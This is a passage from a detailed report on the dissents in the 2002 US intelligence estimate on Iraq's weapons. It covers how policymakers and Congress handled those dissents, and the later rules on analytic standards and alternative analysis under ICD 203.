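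INR's dissent was mainly about the quality of the evidence, and it did not claim that Iraq had no nuclear program. Because INR saw no coherent effort to rebuild the program, it also refused to say when such an effort had begun or when it would produce a weapon. The majority judged that rebuilding had started around December 1998, when UN inspectors left, and that Iraq would probably have a weapon between 2007 and 2009.

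INR was more definite about the tubes, judging it "far more likely" that they had another purpose, probably artillery rockets. It relied on the technical judgment of Energy's experts that the tubes were poorly suited to centrifuges, and added evidence that took no engineering expertise to assess: Iraq was seeking very large quantities, had tested the tubes in a way that did not suggest a centrifuge program, and was making unusually little effort to keep the purchases secret.

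In an annex on page 84 of the estimate, INR assessed the other evidence for reconstitution. It said it was unknown whether a magnet factory that Iraq was planning could make parts for centrifuges. It found Iraq's purchases of machine tools troubling because they could help a renewed program, but said they had begun well before the inspectors left and had no clear link to nuclear work. It called the reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa "highly dubious".

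### Why Energy accepted reconstitution

Energy's dissent in the key judgments is a single sentence in parentheses. In it, the department agreed that Iraq was reconstituting its nuclear program but said the tubes were probably not part of that effort. Energy based its agreement on Iraq's attempts to buy magnets and balancing machines, its efforts to bring nuclear scientists back together, activity at suspect sites, and reports about African uranium.

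The commission called this "a flawed analytical position". Nobody had evidence that Iraq had obtained the magnets or machines, and Energy conceded that nothing showed the magnets were for a nuclear program. Only Energy gave the uranium reports significant weight. Reports from a foreign intelligence service about a deal with Niger later proved to rest on forged documents. One forgery dated a meeting to "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday.

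After rejecting the tubes as evidence, Energy had to rely on the rest of the case, which was not strong enough on its own. The national intelligence officer who ran the coordination meeting said he had questioned Energy about its reasoning and still had not fully understood it. Another former official said Energy's position had "made sense politically but not substantively".

The Energy analyst at the meeting told the commission that nobody had put political pressure on the department, but admitted that Energy had not wanted to say, before a war, that Iraq was not reconstituting its nuclear program. The commission found no evidence that political pressure had influenced the agencies' assessments. Three Democratic senators disagreed in a statement attached to the Senate committee's 2004 report, citing officials' public statements and repeated requests that analysts revise their work. The Energy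 analyst's admission suggests that an agency can soften its position without anyone asking it to, which neither side quite described. It also fits Carlin's complaint that other agencies were content to let INR make the unpopular dissents.

### The Air Force and the drones

The majority also judged that Iraq was developing a drone "probably intended to deliver biological warfare agents". The head of Air Force intelligence dissented. He thought the drone's small size strongly suggested that it was mainly for reconnaissance, although it could deliver chemical or biological agents. Much as in the dispute about the tubes, everyone agreed on what the equipment could do but disagreed about what Iraq wanted it for.

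Only the Air Force formally dissented from the estimate's judgment about Iraq's drones, but an INR analyst also rejected it. He told Senate staff that his failure to join the Air Force's footnote was "probably an example of the speed of the process". According to Paul Kerr's article, the committee found that most analysts thought the drones were for conventional missions. If so, the estimate presented a minority opinion as the agencies' main judgment and the more common opinion as a lone dissent.

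The agencies moved toward the Air Force's position within months. A January 2003 estimate said only that Iraq "may be" modifying drones to deliver chemical or biological agents. This time the DIA and the Army joined the Air Force in dissenting, even from that weaker claim.

The agencies also disagreed about mapping software. A buyer for Iraq's drone program had tried to acquire route-planning software that covered the United States, and the 2002 estimate treated this as a strong sign that Iraq was considering attacks there. Before the estimate appeared, the CIA received information that the buyer might not have realized the software covered only the United States. The Senate Intelligence Committee found that the CIA neither put this information in the estimate nor shared it with analysts at other agencies, so those analysts could not base a dissent on it.

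### What investigators found

UN inspectors made the first independent check on the dissents before the war. They returned to Iraq on November 27, 2002 and, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, made 237 nuclear inspections at 148 sites. On March 7, 2003 the head of the IAEA reported that they had found no indication of resumed nuclear activity and that the tubes had nothing to do with centrifuges. The CIA was not persuaded, and the United States invaded Iraq later that month.

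After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country for weapons and interviewed the scientists and officials who would have built them. It reported in September 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991 and had not tried to rebuild it. Saddam had kept former nuclear scientists employed, and several senior Iraqi officials assumed he would restart the program once the UN lifted its sanctions. But the group found no evidence that the scientists were doing weapons work, and their expertise had declined.

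The group concluded that the tubes were most likely for 81-millimeter rockets. The former head of Iraq's centrifuge program told investigators that it would not have been reasonable to use them as rotors. Iraq also already had 500 tons of 120-millimeter-diameter aluminum shafts, imported before 1990. A wider tube would have made a better centrifuge, but Iraq was using these shafts in its rocket work.

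The strict tolerances turned out to have an ordinary explanation. The rockets were inaccurate, and the official in charge of military industry wanted quick results. Engineers who were afraid of him tightened the specifications instead of finding out what was wrong. The CIA had also considered it suspicious that Iraq wanted a protective coating on a rocket part, but Iraq wanted the coating because poorly stored tubes had corroded, causing some rockets to misfire.

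Some evidence complicated the rocket explanation. Iraq had previously used less precise tubes, and just before the war it accepted lower-quality ones made at home while still trying to buy better ones abroad. The Survey Group attributed this largely to bureaucratic inefficiency and fear. Charles Duelfer, who led the group, went further than its written report. The Arms Control Association reported that he testified the tubes were solely for conventional rockets.

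The Senate committee had already judged the analysis in its July 2004 report, using the evidence available in 2002 and not the postwar findings. In Conclusion 27, it found that the intelligence did not support the judgment that Iraq was reconstituting its nuclear program, and it explicitly agreed with INR's alternative view. This is better evidence that INR had reasoned well than a later finding that it had been right about Iraq, because an agency can reason badly and still guess correctly.

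The Senate Intelligence Committee compared the estimate with the postwar findings in 2006. Together, the inquiries support the following verdicts on the dissenters:

- **INR** was right that the evidence for reconstitution was inadequate and that the tubes were probably for rockets. It even conceded slightly too much when it said that Iraq was making at least a limited effort to acquire nuclear capabilities, since the Survey Group found attempts to preserve expertise but no renewed weapons work.
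- **Energy** was right about the tubes and wrong about reconstitution.
- **The Air Force** was probably right about the drones. The Survey Group concluded that they were for reconnaissance and electronic warfare. The small ones could have delivered chemical or biological agents if Iraq had added a sprayer, but the group found no evidence that it intended to. The group could not settle whether an older, abandoned project to convert training jets into drones had once had such a purpose.

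The CIA, DIA, NSA and imagery agency were wrong about both the tubes and reconstitution. Some people defended the agencies by asking how anyone could have concluded that Saddam had *no* weapons, given his record and his obstruction of inspectors. The commission partly agreed, finding it reasonable that analysts had suspected a hidden program, but it thought they had come to presume the program existed and effectively demanded proof that it didn't. It also faulted them for not telling policymakers how thin their evidence was, a criticism that influenced the later rules on analysis. By March 2005 the CIA's analysts had accepted that the tubes were most likely for rockets, but the agency had not published a reassessment.

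### The judgments that nobody disputed

No agency recorded a dissent from the main judgments on chemical and biological weapons. The declassified key judgments contain none, and the Senate committee's 2006 report, which notes agencies' published dissents, lists none from these judgments. Yet they were as wrong as the nuclear one. The Survey Group found that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and had probably destroyed its biological ones by 1992. The agencies had expressed high confidence that Iraq had biological weapons, but only moderate confidence in the disputed nuclear judgment.

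Some analysts who worked on the estimate later said its wording was too strong. The key judgments state flatly that Baghdad "has" chemical and biological weapons. CIA analysts told Senate staff they would have preferred "we judge" or "we assess", which would at least have shown readers that this was an inference. An INR analyst said the agencies had failed to coordinate the key judgments properly. Nobody wrote a dissent about the problem, either because nobody considered it serious enough or perhaps because nobody had time.

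Much of the biological case came from one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer codenamed Curveball, who claimed that Iraq was making biological agents in mobile laboratories. A foreign intelligence service questioned him and passed on what he said, but would not let the Americans interview him. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the DIA circulated almost 100 reports from him. Officers in the CIA's operations branch had raised concerns about him in cables, but the CIA did not pass these on to analysts at other agencies. After the war, the CIA and DIA concluded that he had invented his access to the laboratories.

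Kent remembered that agencies disagreed over what the evidence meant, never because one of them had evidence that the others lacked. But the CIA had information about Curveball and the mapping software that the other agencies lacked, and it gave reason for doubt. INR and Energy could argue about the tubes because Energy had studied the samples and published its own analysis. An outside analyst looking at Curveball's claims would have seen dozens of apparently detailed reports and no reason to distrust them.

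The judgment that Iraq had recently made more chemical weapons depended heavily on sightings of one kind of tanker truck. Iraq had used such trucks around chemical weapons before 1991, so when analysts saw them in satellite images of storage depots, they inferred that Iraq was moving chemical munitions. They then inferred from the apparent scale of the movements that Iraq must have resumed production. The Senate Intelligence Committee criticized the estimate for not warning readers that if the first inference was wrong, the later ones would probably be wrong too. The Survey Group learned that Iraq had also used the trucks to carry water.

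INR raised this possibility before the war, but not in the estimate. On January 31, 2003, in comments on a draft of Secretary of State Colin Powell's speech to the United Nations, it pointed out that the supposed decontamination vehicles were water trucks, which could have legitimate uses. By then, four months had passed without a recorded dissent from the judgment that Iraq had chemical weapons.

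## Do decision-makers use the dissents they are given?

The dissents in the 2002 estimate reached the White House and Secretary of State Colin Powell before the war, at least in outline. They changed some of the wording officials used in public, but there is little sign that they changed the decision to invade. Few members of Congress read them in full, and the public could not read the agencies' own text until July 2003, four months after the invasion began.

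### What officials heard before the estimate

The CIA had been telling officials about the aluminum tubes for more than a year before the estimate was written, and it had better access to those officials than INR or the Energy Department did. In a New York Times investigation, *How the White House Embraced Disputed Arms Intelligence*, Barstow, Broad and Gerth (2004) reported that the CIA wrote at least 15 papers on the tubes between April 2001 and September 2002. Many went only to senior policymakers, so the agencies that disagreed had no chance to answer them. CIA officials insisted that the papers described the debate in general terms, but several congressional and intelligence officials with access to the papers said that none mentioned Energy's dissent.

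CIA analysts also prepared the president's daily brief, a set of short articles he received each morning. The presidential commission's *Case Study* found that the articles were too short to convey much uncertainty and that their headlines conveyed none. Frequent articles on one topic also gave the impression that evidence was accumulating, even when the reports behind them all came from the same source.

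The CIA was more open in person. A senior administration official told Barstow and colleagues that he remembered at least six CIA briefings on the tubes and knew by late 2001 that the agencies disagreed. Energy had also published its rocket finding in May 2001, in a secret newsletter that the White House could read online. But word was slow to reach the most senior officials. George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, told Senate investigators that he learned of the dispute only in September 2002. Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, knew there was a debate when she said on CNN on September 8 that the tubes were "only really suited for nuclear weapons programs". Two officials said she heard about the rocket explanation soon afterward.

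A standing committee of nuclear experts from across the government could have examined the dispute. It held one session in early August 2002, postponed the second and never held the third. An official involved said the committee had been "overcome by events".

CIA analysts also gave officials a reason to distrust the rocket explanation by describing it as an Iraqi cover story. One senior CIA official recalled warning members of Congress in a closed session not to mention rockets in public, because Iraq would then adopt that explanation. A listener who accepted the warning would have thought that Energy's scientists had arrived at the story Iraq wanted Americans to believe.

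### Where the dissents appeared

The estimate disclosed INR's dissent in the opening paragraph of the declassified *Key Judgments*, which ends by directing readers to INR's alternative view at the end of the section. The *Key Judgments* gave Energy's view only a parenthesis, and the fuller arguments were in an annex of about ten pages near the back. In Frontline's collection of interviews, *the october '02 national intelligence estimate*, McLaughlin, then the CIA's deputy director, put the dissents at 10 to 15 pages in total, including three full pages from Energy.

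A hurried reader would therefore have learned that Energy doubted the tubes were for centrifuges, but not why. The main text made this worse with a chart that compared the tubes to an old centrifuge design but left out the matching dimensions of Iraq's own rocket.

McLaughlin conceded that the opening pages were stated too confidently, but he also described the pressure on analysts to write that way. When they put the uncertainties first, he said, policymakers often reply that they know about them and just want to hear what the analysts think.

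### The President's Summary

The National Intelligence Council condensed the estimate's more than 90 pages into a one-page President's Summary, which the heads of the agencies approved. There are two conflicting accounts of what the summary included about the dissents.

*Bush and CIA Won't Release Paper* (Jehl 2004) reports that the summary contained none of the dissents, according to congressional officials who cited notes taken by Senate staff. As quoted in *What Bush Was Told About Iraq* (Waas 2006), however, the summary given to President Bush stated that "most agencies judge" the tubes were related to uranium enrichment, while INR and Energy believed they "more likely are intended for conventional weapons uses". Tenet handed Bush the page and was present while he read it.

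Waas's account is more convincing because he gives the wording, while Jehl's sources were describing notes on a document that the staff could not keep. A senior administration official also told Barstow and colleagues that Bush learned of the debate at about this time, which fits Waas's account. But Waas did not name his sources, and the White House had refused to release the page.

Even if Waas is right, the sentence he quotes gives Bush no reason to prefer the minority view. It names two agencies and gives their conclusion, but doesn't mention their evidence or Energy's expertise in centrifuges.

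Papers sent to officials after the estimate did not consistently include its dissents. On January 10, 2003, Rice, Vice President Dick Cheney and dozens of others received a memorandum that, according to Waas, discussed the view of INR, Energy and the UN's nuclear inspectors that the tubes were for conventional weapons. But when CIA analysts assessed Iraq's December 2002 weapons declaration for Bush, they did not let experts at Energy or the State Department review their paper. Kerr notes that the analysis also left out INR's dissent about uranium from Africa.

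### The public white paper

On October 4, 2002, a week before the Senate voted on the war, the CIA published an unclassified white paper on Iraq's weapons. *Report Says CIA Distorted Iraq Data* (Priest, 2004) described the white paper as the public's only look at the intelligence.

The Carnegie Endowment's *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (2004) compared the white paper with the declassified parts of the estimate. The CIA had removed "we judge" or "we assess" from five key findings, so that inferences read as facts. It had also deleted the box giving the agencies' levels of confidence, and all mention of INR, Energy and the Air Force as dissenters. Where agencies disagreed, the white paper referred to what "most analysts" believed. It did say that some analysts thought the tubes were probably for conventional weapons, but an ordinary reader could not have known that those analysts included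 the Energy Department's centrifuge specialists.

The Senate Intelligence Committee later concluded that the white paper had misrepresented the classified estimate. McLaughlin blamed haste. He told Frontline that the CIA had written most of the white paper before the estimate, set it aside, and then hurriedly attached a summary taken from the estimate. The National Security Archive, a research group that obtains secret government records, confirmed part of this when it found a draft much older than the estimate. But it also found that every change between the draft and the published version strengthened the case against Iraq. Haste could explain an omission, but it is a poor explanation for this pattern. The differences between the white paper and the estimate were less one-sided, since the white paper also left out some alarming claims, such as one about genetically engineered biological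 weapons.

Senator John Kerry's explanation of his vote for the war shows how a reader of the white paper could miss the agencies' disagreement. Kerry, who had not read the full estimate, cited the CIA's report and said that all US intelligence experts agreed that Iraq was seeking nuclear weapons. This was almost defensible, because INR accepted that Saddam Hussein wanted them. But Kerry did not mention that the agencies had disagreed over whether Saddam was rebuilding a program to make them.

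Senators who knew about the dissents could not easily correct the public record. Several Democrats told Barstow and colleagues that secrecy rules had kept them from discussing what they heard in closed hearings. On September 13 the Energy Department ordered its employees not to talk to reporters about the tubes. Some of its scientists quietly helped a private arms-control group publish their unclassified arguments, but few newspapers covered the group's reports, partly because reporters did not know the scientists had contributed to them.

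### Powell at the United Nations

Powell had more opportunity to use INR's dissent than anyone else, because INR worked for him. Its analysts had sent him a report on the tubes a year earlier. In the days before his speech to the UN Security Council on February 5, 2003, they sent him detailed memos on the drafts, warning of "egregious errors" in the passages about the tubes.

INR's objections to drafts of Powell's speech had some effect. One draft had Powell say that the tubes were so precisely made that the pressure of his hand would deform one, and that line was removed. Kerr reports that most, but not all, of the material INR objected to was removed. Powell also told the council that experts disagreed about the tubes, which neither Bush nor Cheney had told the public.

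But Powell's account of the disagreement was misleading. He said that most US experts thought the tubes were for centrifuges, while other experts "and the Iraqis themselves" said they were for rockets. Most *agencies* did favor centrifuges, but a senior official at Oak Ridge said that the vast majority of nuclear scientists in the Energy Department's laboratories disagreed with the CIA. Some of these scientists told Barstow and colleagues they were offended that Powell had grouped them with Saddam's government.

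Powell also said that the tubes' tolerances far exceeded US requirements for comparable rockets. Two days earlier, INR had warned him against using those words, because a similar American rocket used the same alloy and had similar tolerances.

Powell's spokesman later explained that the secretary's task was to present the views of the United States, so he had followed the overall judgment of the intelligence community. This defense has some merit, because an estimate's main judgment is the official one, and a secretary of state who was free to choose among the agencies could always choose the one that suited him. The Congressional Research Service warns about this kind of "cherry picking". But following the overall judgment did not require Powell to repeat a factual claim that his own experts had just told him was wrong.

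### How many members of Congress read it?

Every member of Congress could read the full estimate, but only in a secure room at the Capitol. No reliable count exists of how many did.

Counts of how many senators read the full National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq range from at most six to 22. Jackson's *U.S. Intelligence on WMDs in Iraq*, a FactCheck.org page, quotes a Washington Post article of April 2004 in which congressional aides responsible for protecting the document said that no more than six senators and a handful of House members had read beyond the five-page summary. In The Hill's June 2007 survey, *Few senators read Iraq NIE report*, 22 senators said they had read it before the vote on the war, and the offices of another 38 said that the senator had not read it or could not recall. A former senior intelligence staffer was certain that fewer than ten had.

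The true number is probably closer to the Post's, because by 2007 the war was unpopular and it was embarrassing to admit not having read the estimate. John Edwards, who sat on the Intelligence Committee, said he had read it and then retracted the claim. The Post's figure is also uncertain, since the committee told The Hill that no record existed of who had read the document.

Members who did not read the full text could still have seen the dissents. If the five-page summary was the key judgments, as seems likely, anyone who finished it would have found INR's two paragraphs. Many members relied on briefings instead. Hillary Clinton was one of them, according to PolitiFact's *When a briefing isn't as good as a book*.

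Two senators linked their votes against the war to reading the estimate. Bob Graham, who chaired the Intelligence Committee and had urged colleagues to read it, called it "pocked with dissent" and said that reading it led him to vote no. But he also told Barstow and colleagues that the dispute over the tubes had reinforced doubts he already had about the CIA. Patrick Leahy said the findings were enough to make him vote no. Neither is on record as having planned to vote yes before reading the estimate.

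Others read the same estimate and came to the opposite conclusion. Pat Roberts said it had persuaded him that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, and Joseph Biden, who said he had read it, voted for the war. In August 2002 the UN's nuclear inspectors in Vienna told Dianne Feinstein that they saw no sign of a revived nuclear program, yet in the October debate she said the great danger was nuclear and backed the resolution.

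The Senate passed the resolution by 77 votes to 23. Because Cheney could break a tie, 28 supporters would have had to switch sides to defeat it. Senators who read the estimate, such as Roberts and Biden, still voted for the resolution, so it is doubtful that that many would have switched if more senators had read it.

### Why the dissents changed so little

The CIA's removal of a dissent is enough to explain why the public did not weigh it, and it explains part of what happened in Congress. But it does not explain what Powell did, and it probably does not explain what the White House did from October 2002 onward. If Jehl's sources were right about the President's Summary, Bush may not have read the dissents on that page, but his senior advisers had the full estimate and then the January memorandum.

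There is better evidence that the White House saw the dissents and discounted them. In September 2002 an unnamed senior official dismissed the dispute to the New York Times as a "footnote, not a split". Officials later gave several reasons for siding with the CIA:

- Tenet had repeatedly assured them that the tubes were for centrifuges.
- Energy had never said that the tubes *could not* work in a centrifuge.
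- Energy agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program, whatever the tubes were for.

The last two reasons came from how Energy framed its dissent. It accepted the main conclusion and called the majority's explanation only unlikely, which made its dissent easy to overrule.

The clearest example of an official using a dissent comes from Bush's State of the Union address in January 2003. Bush said that Iraq had tried to buy tubes "suitable for nuclear weapons production". A senior official who helped to check the speech told Barstow and colleagues that the wording was chosen to reflect the Energy Department's doubts, since it did not claim that Iraq would use the tubes in centrifuges. Few listeners would have noticed the distinction. The White House used the dissent to make its claim harder to fault, but did not tell the audience about the dispute.

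A third possibility is that the decision never depended on the dispute. The timing supports this. The White House was already refining its invasion plans in the summer of 2002. On August 26, more than a month before the estimate appeared, Cheney declared that Saddam had resumed his efforts to acquire nuclear weapons. Congress, not the White House, asked for the estimate. In January 2003, White House officials working on Powell's speech told the intelligence agencies that they thought "the nuclear case was weak" and then asked for more evidence to support it.

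Cheney had also said in September 2002 that Americans tend to assume they have all the evidence, when they might have 10 or 30 percent of it. He thought the part they did have showed that Saddam was seeking nuclear weapons. INR objected that the available evidence did not justify this conclusion. However prominently the agencies print that objection, it will not persuade someone who is more worried about what the missing evidence might show.

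A second estimate, delivered in January 2003, is an even better test because it shows how the administration treated a judgment the agencies shared. According to Waas, they agreed unanimously that Saddam was unlikely to attack the United States unless a war threatened his regime or he wanted revenge for one. INR dissented only to say that he was unlikely to attack secretly even then. Bush received a one-page summary of this estimate as well. He continued to warn that Iraq might help terrorists strike America, and in the State of the Union address he rejected the argument that the country should wait until the threat was imminent. If the agencies' agreed judgment did not slow the administration down, a clearer footnote about the tubes probably would not have either. Administration officials replied that they had reason to distrust the CIA because its earlier intelligence on Iraq had been poor.

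This explanation is weaker for Congress. The war resolution also cited Iraq's violations of UN resolutions, its repression of its own people and its support for terrorists, and no agency had disputed that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. A senator could have accepted all of INR's dissent and still voted for the resolution. But many supporters stressed the nuclear threat, and Ron Wyden, who voted no, called it "the national security knock-out punch".

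Intelligence had changed votes before. According to the Congressional Research Service, assessments in late 1990 predicted that a war to expel Iraq from Kuwait would last at least six months and cause many casualties. Largely because of this, several senators voted against that war, including Sam Nunn, chairman of the Armed Services Committee. The ground war ended in days, and Nunn said his vote had ended any thought of running for president. Senators who remembered this in 2002 had a political reason not to base their votes on cautious intelligence again.

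### Experiments on conflicting experts

In experiments, people also tend to respond badly to open disagreement, though professionals do better than the Iraq case would suggest.

In *Conflict Aversion* (1999), the psychologist Michael Smithson compared two ways of presenting the same uncertainty. For example, one witness might say a truck carried weapons while an equally believable witness says it carried water, or both might say it carried either weapons or water. In three studies, people generally preferred sources who agreed on something vague to sources who contradicted each other, and thought the contradicting sources were less credible. When the possible outcome was bad, preferences were almost evenly split, but the contradicting sources still lost credibility.

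An honest account of a dispute may make an estimate's authors look less reliable than vague wording such as "a serious possibility", which Sherman Kent complained about. This is a problem for anyone who wants agencies to print their disagreements.

In *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better Than Conflicting Expertise?* (2011), Laure Cabantous and colleagues asked American insurers to set premiums for hypothetical fires, floods and hurricanes. Some insurers worked from an agreed probability, some from a range that two groups of experts both accepted, and some from two precise figures that conflicted. The insurers charged more under either kind of uncertainty than for a known risk. For floods and hurricanes, they tended to charge more when the experts conflicted than when they shared a range, but for house fires they charged less. The insurers therefore used the disagreement and did not treat it as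 equivalent to a range. But senators have to vote yes or no, so they can't make a small adjustment for doubt as insurers can with a premium.

In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017), Jeffrey Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser gave national security professionals hypothetical decisions, with the chances expressed in either words or numbers. Those who saw numbers were less willing to support risky actions and more willing to gather further information. The study did not test dissents, but it suggests that stating chances precisely can make officials more cautious.

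In *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making* (2018), Friedman and Zeckhauser separated three things that analysts often combine under "confidence": the reliability of the evidence, the range of reasonable opinion, and how far new information might change the judgment. Each affected how national security professionals evaluated a decision. So officials can take a spread of opinion into account when someone presents it separately. But the participants were judging hypothetical cases, with no public position to defend and no troops already on the way.

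Members of the public seem to react less well. Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice found in *A Review of the Effects of Uncertainty in Public Science Communication* (2020) that reports of disagreement among scientists tended to have negative effects, such as lower trust. Quantified uncertainty, such as an error range, had positive effects or none. None of these experiments gave people a main judgment with a named agency's dissent attached, as an estimate does, so they cannot show whether that form would do better.

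### A record for later overseers

A dissent that officials ignore can still help people who investigate them, because it records what an agency thought on a particular date. In July 2003 Rice told reporters that nobody had told the president, the vice president or her of any doubts about the intelligence behind the estimate. A week later the administration declassified parts of the estimate, including INR's dissent on the tubes. Anyone could then see that the estimate had included doubts, whether or not Rice had read them.

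Investigators later relied on the same dissents. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Whether Public Statements Regarding Iraq by U.S. Government Officials Were Substantiated* (2008) compared officials' speeches with the intelligence available to them. A passage that the Democratic Caucus's Senate Journal quotes from it mentions the estimate's "clear dissenting views" on the nuclear program. The political argument continued despite the dissents. Kit Bond, the committee's senior Republican, accused the Democrats of distorting the committee's earlier findings to prove that the administration had misused intelligence, according to 6abc's *White House misused intelligence*.

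The committee also could not show who had read what, because the White House refused to hand over the President's Summary. It claimed executive privilege, the president's right to keep some advice confidential. Jehl reports that 80 copies had gone to the White House. During the first phase of the inquiry, the committee's investigators were not allowed to interview White House officials about the tubes.

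Still, because of the dissents, officials could not credibly use the excuse that every agency had made the same mistake about Iraq's nuclear program, though they could say so about its chemical and biological weapons.

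## What do the rules now require, and do they improve analysis?

In December 2004, after the September 11 attacks and the Iraq estimate, Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act, which created the post of Director of National Intelligence. That act, its later amendments and a directive from the director's office now govern how analysts handle disagreement, in short daily papers as well as estimates. Trained reviewers can probably judge fairly consistently whether a paper follows these rules, but there is little evidence that papers that follow them are right more often.

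### What the law requires

The U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* requires national intelligence estimates to include the agencies' alternative views, but it does not extend this requirement to less formal assessments that also state the judgment of the whole intelligence community.

A broader duty in the U.S. Code fills most of that gap. The director must ensure that analysts fully consider substantial differences in judgment, bring them to policymakers' attention and document them in their papers. Until December 2022, this duty covered all differences but did not require anyone to write them down. Spoken remarks, such as the CIA briefers' mentions of the dispute over Iraq's aluminum tubes, could have satisfied the old wording but would no longer be enough. Someone still has to decide which differences are substantial, and a drafter who wants a tidy paper has a reason to classify few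 of them that way.

The director must also ensure that the agencies regularly carry out competitive analysis, the method behind Team B. The provision does not specify a schedule or who should see the results.

The 2004 act required the director to put someone in charge of checking finished intelligence. According to the U.S. Code's *Assignment of responsibilities relating to analytic integrity*, this reviewer may not help to produce any of it. The reviewer chooses subjects each year and examines papers on them in detail. The review should check whether the papers describe their sources properly, express uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions and "incorporate, where appropriate, alternative analyses". This does not by itself require analysts to write alternative analyses.

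Section 1020 of the act required an official whom analysts could approach about bias, political pressure or poor methods. This official, called the ombudsman or, in current documents, the "ombuds", can counsel analysts, arbitrate, make recommendations and open inquiries. The act offered this help only to analysts in the director's own office. The office later extended it to analysts at the other agencies, who must first use their own agency's procedures unless they doubt those procedures would keep their complaint confidential.

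An ombuds might have helped John Horton, who resigned in 1984 over the estimate on Mexico and had no agency that could dissent for him. But the ombuds has no stated power to change a judgment or attach a dissent to it. The ombuds also reports to the deputy director who runs the reviews of analysis, although the rules require the ombuds to operate independently and hold no other post in the office.

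In December 2025, Congress repealed the annual briefing at which the director told the intelligence committees what the reviews had found, and added an annual survey of intelligence employees about objectivity. In the version described in the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 2342, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), each agency head would have surveyed their own staff. The enacted version gives the job to the director's reviewer, which is better because employees may hesitate to tell their own chief that the agency slants its work.

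The congressional committees are still entitled to an annual report on complaints made to the ombuds, with a list of the papers concerned, but they no longer have the same right to learn how ordinary papers scored. The reporting requirement expires in December 2027, along with a rule that every analyst take yearly training in the standards. The rules may change again, because a fiscal year 2027 bill that the Senate committee reported in August 2026 has a section titled "Analytic standards for all-source intelligence products".

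### Fingar's reforms

The detailed rules are in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) first issued in June 2007. The current text is ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), amended twice, most recently in June 2023.

Thomas Fingar, a former head of INR, oversaw the first version of the directive as the director's first deputy for analysis. It was part of a program he called "Analytic Transformation", which also included a basic course for all analysts, rotations between agencies and annual reviews of their work (Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman, *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, 2018). Marchio, who joined the office as an evaluator in 2006 and led the rewrite of the directive in 2014, also worked on a guide to good practice for analysts applying the standards.

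Fingar also chaired the National Intelligence Council, whose estimates began to present disagreement differently. The 2002 estimate on Iraq put INR's case about the nuclear program at the end of the key judgments. The 2007 estimate on Iran gave the majority's date for when Iran could produce enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon, followed directly by INR's later date and the reason for it.

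### Likelihood and confidence in ICD 203

ICD 203 has nine standards of "tradecraft", the working methods of analysis. The second concerns uncertainty. Analysts who express a likelihood in words must use one of two sets of seven terms:

| Probability | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | Almost no chance | Remote |
| 5–20% | Very unlikely | Highly improbable |
| 20–45% | Unlikely | Improbable |
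| 45–55% | Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | Likely | Probable |
| 80–95% | Very likely | Highly probable |
| 95–99% | Almost certain | Nearly certain |

These terms are more precise than those in the 2007 Iran estimate, where "probably" meant any chance better than even. In 1951, Sherman Kent's colleagues gave odds for "a serious possibility" that ranged from 20 to 80 percent. This table would have exposed their disagreement, because most of them would have had to choose different terms.

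A shared band can still conceal some disagreement. If one agency puts the chance at 56 percent and another at 79, both can write "likely", and a reader will think they agree. The directive does not prevent analysts from giving a number as well.

Analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. They cannot write "we have low confidence that Norland will probably test a missile", because a reader may take "low confidence" to mean that the test is unlikely. They could instead write, "Norland will probably test a missile within a year. Our confidence in this judgment is low because Norland may have planted the orders we intercepted."

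The second version is clearer, mostly because it gives the reason. The ban only separates the two ideas, but the directive also tells analysts to explain why they are uncertain and, where appropriate, to name developments that would raise or lower their uncertainty. An agency that wrote only "our confidence is low" would obey the ban without telling the president why.

### Alternatives when nobody dissents

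The fourth standard calls for analysis of alternatives. Papers should identify and assess plausible rival hypotheses, discussing matters such as each one's assumptions, likelihood or implications for the United States. They should also give indicators, which are things collectors might observe that would make an alternative more or less likely. Under the directive, this analysis is especially important when a question is very uncertain or complex, or when an improbable event would have serious consequences.

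For the aluminum tubes, the alternative hypothesis was that Iraq wanted them for rockets. This assumed that Iraqi engineers might demand more precision than a rocket needs. A good indicator would have been a match between the tubes and a known rocket. If the drafters had written this indicator down, the CIA would have found it harder to decide that it did not need the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had probably copied.

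But Energy and INR had already raised the rocket explanation. The standard would have been more valuable on chemical weapons, where no agency dissented from a judgment that rested heavily on sightings of tanker trucks. Under the fourth standard, the drafters should have considered what else the trucks might be doing. Under the third, they should also have stated any assumption their argument depended on and explained what would follow if it was wrong. They would have had to write that if the trucks were carrying water, most of the case for renewed production would fail.

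The best argument for requiring alternatives is that agencies dissent only when they have noticed a problem, think it important and are willing to take the trouble. A required alternative doesn't depend on any of that, but it does depend on the drafters, who may put little effort into an explanation they think is wrong.

The rule on disagreement between agencies is less prominent. It is the last sentence of the seventh standard, most of which tells analysts to explain how a judgment differs from earlier ones. Analysts should fully consider significant differences, "such as between two IC analytic elements", and bring them to customers' attention. ("IC" is the intelligence community, and "customers" are the officials who read its papers.)

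The directive does not specify where a dissent should appear, whether it must name the dissenting agency, or how much of the agency's reasoning it must include. The sentence "some analysts disagree" might meet the requirement. The President's Summary of 2002, as Waas quotes it, probably would have, since it named INR and Energy and gave their conclusion, though not their evidence.

Every analytic paper must be consistent with the standards, but analysts may adapt how they apply them to suit the paper's purpose, readers and deadline. Most of the detailed instructions use "should" rather than "must". Some flexibility is sensible, since a half-page warning of an attack shouldn't have to set out five hypotheses. But alternatives are easiest to leave out of short papers, and the CIA's short papers on the tubes caused much of the harm in 2001 and 2002.

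### Can reviewers tell whether a paper meets the standards?

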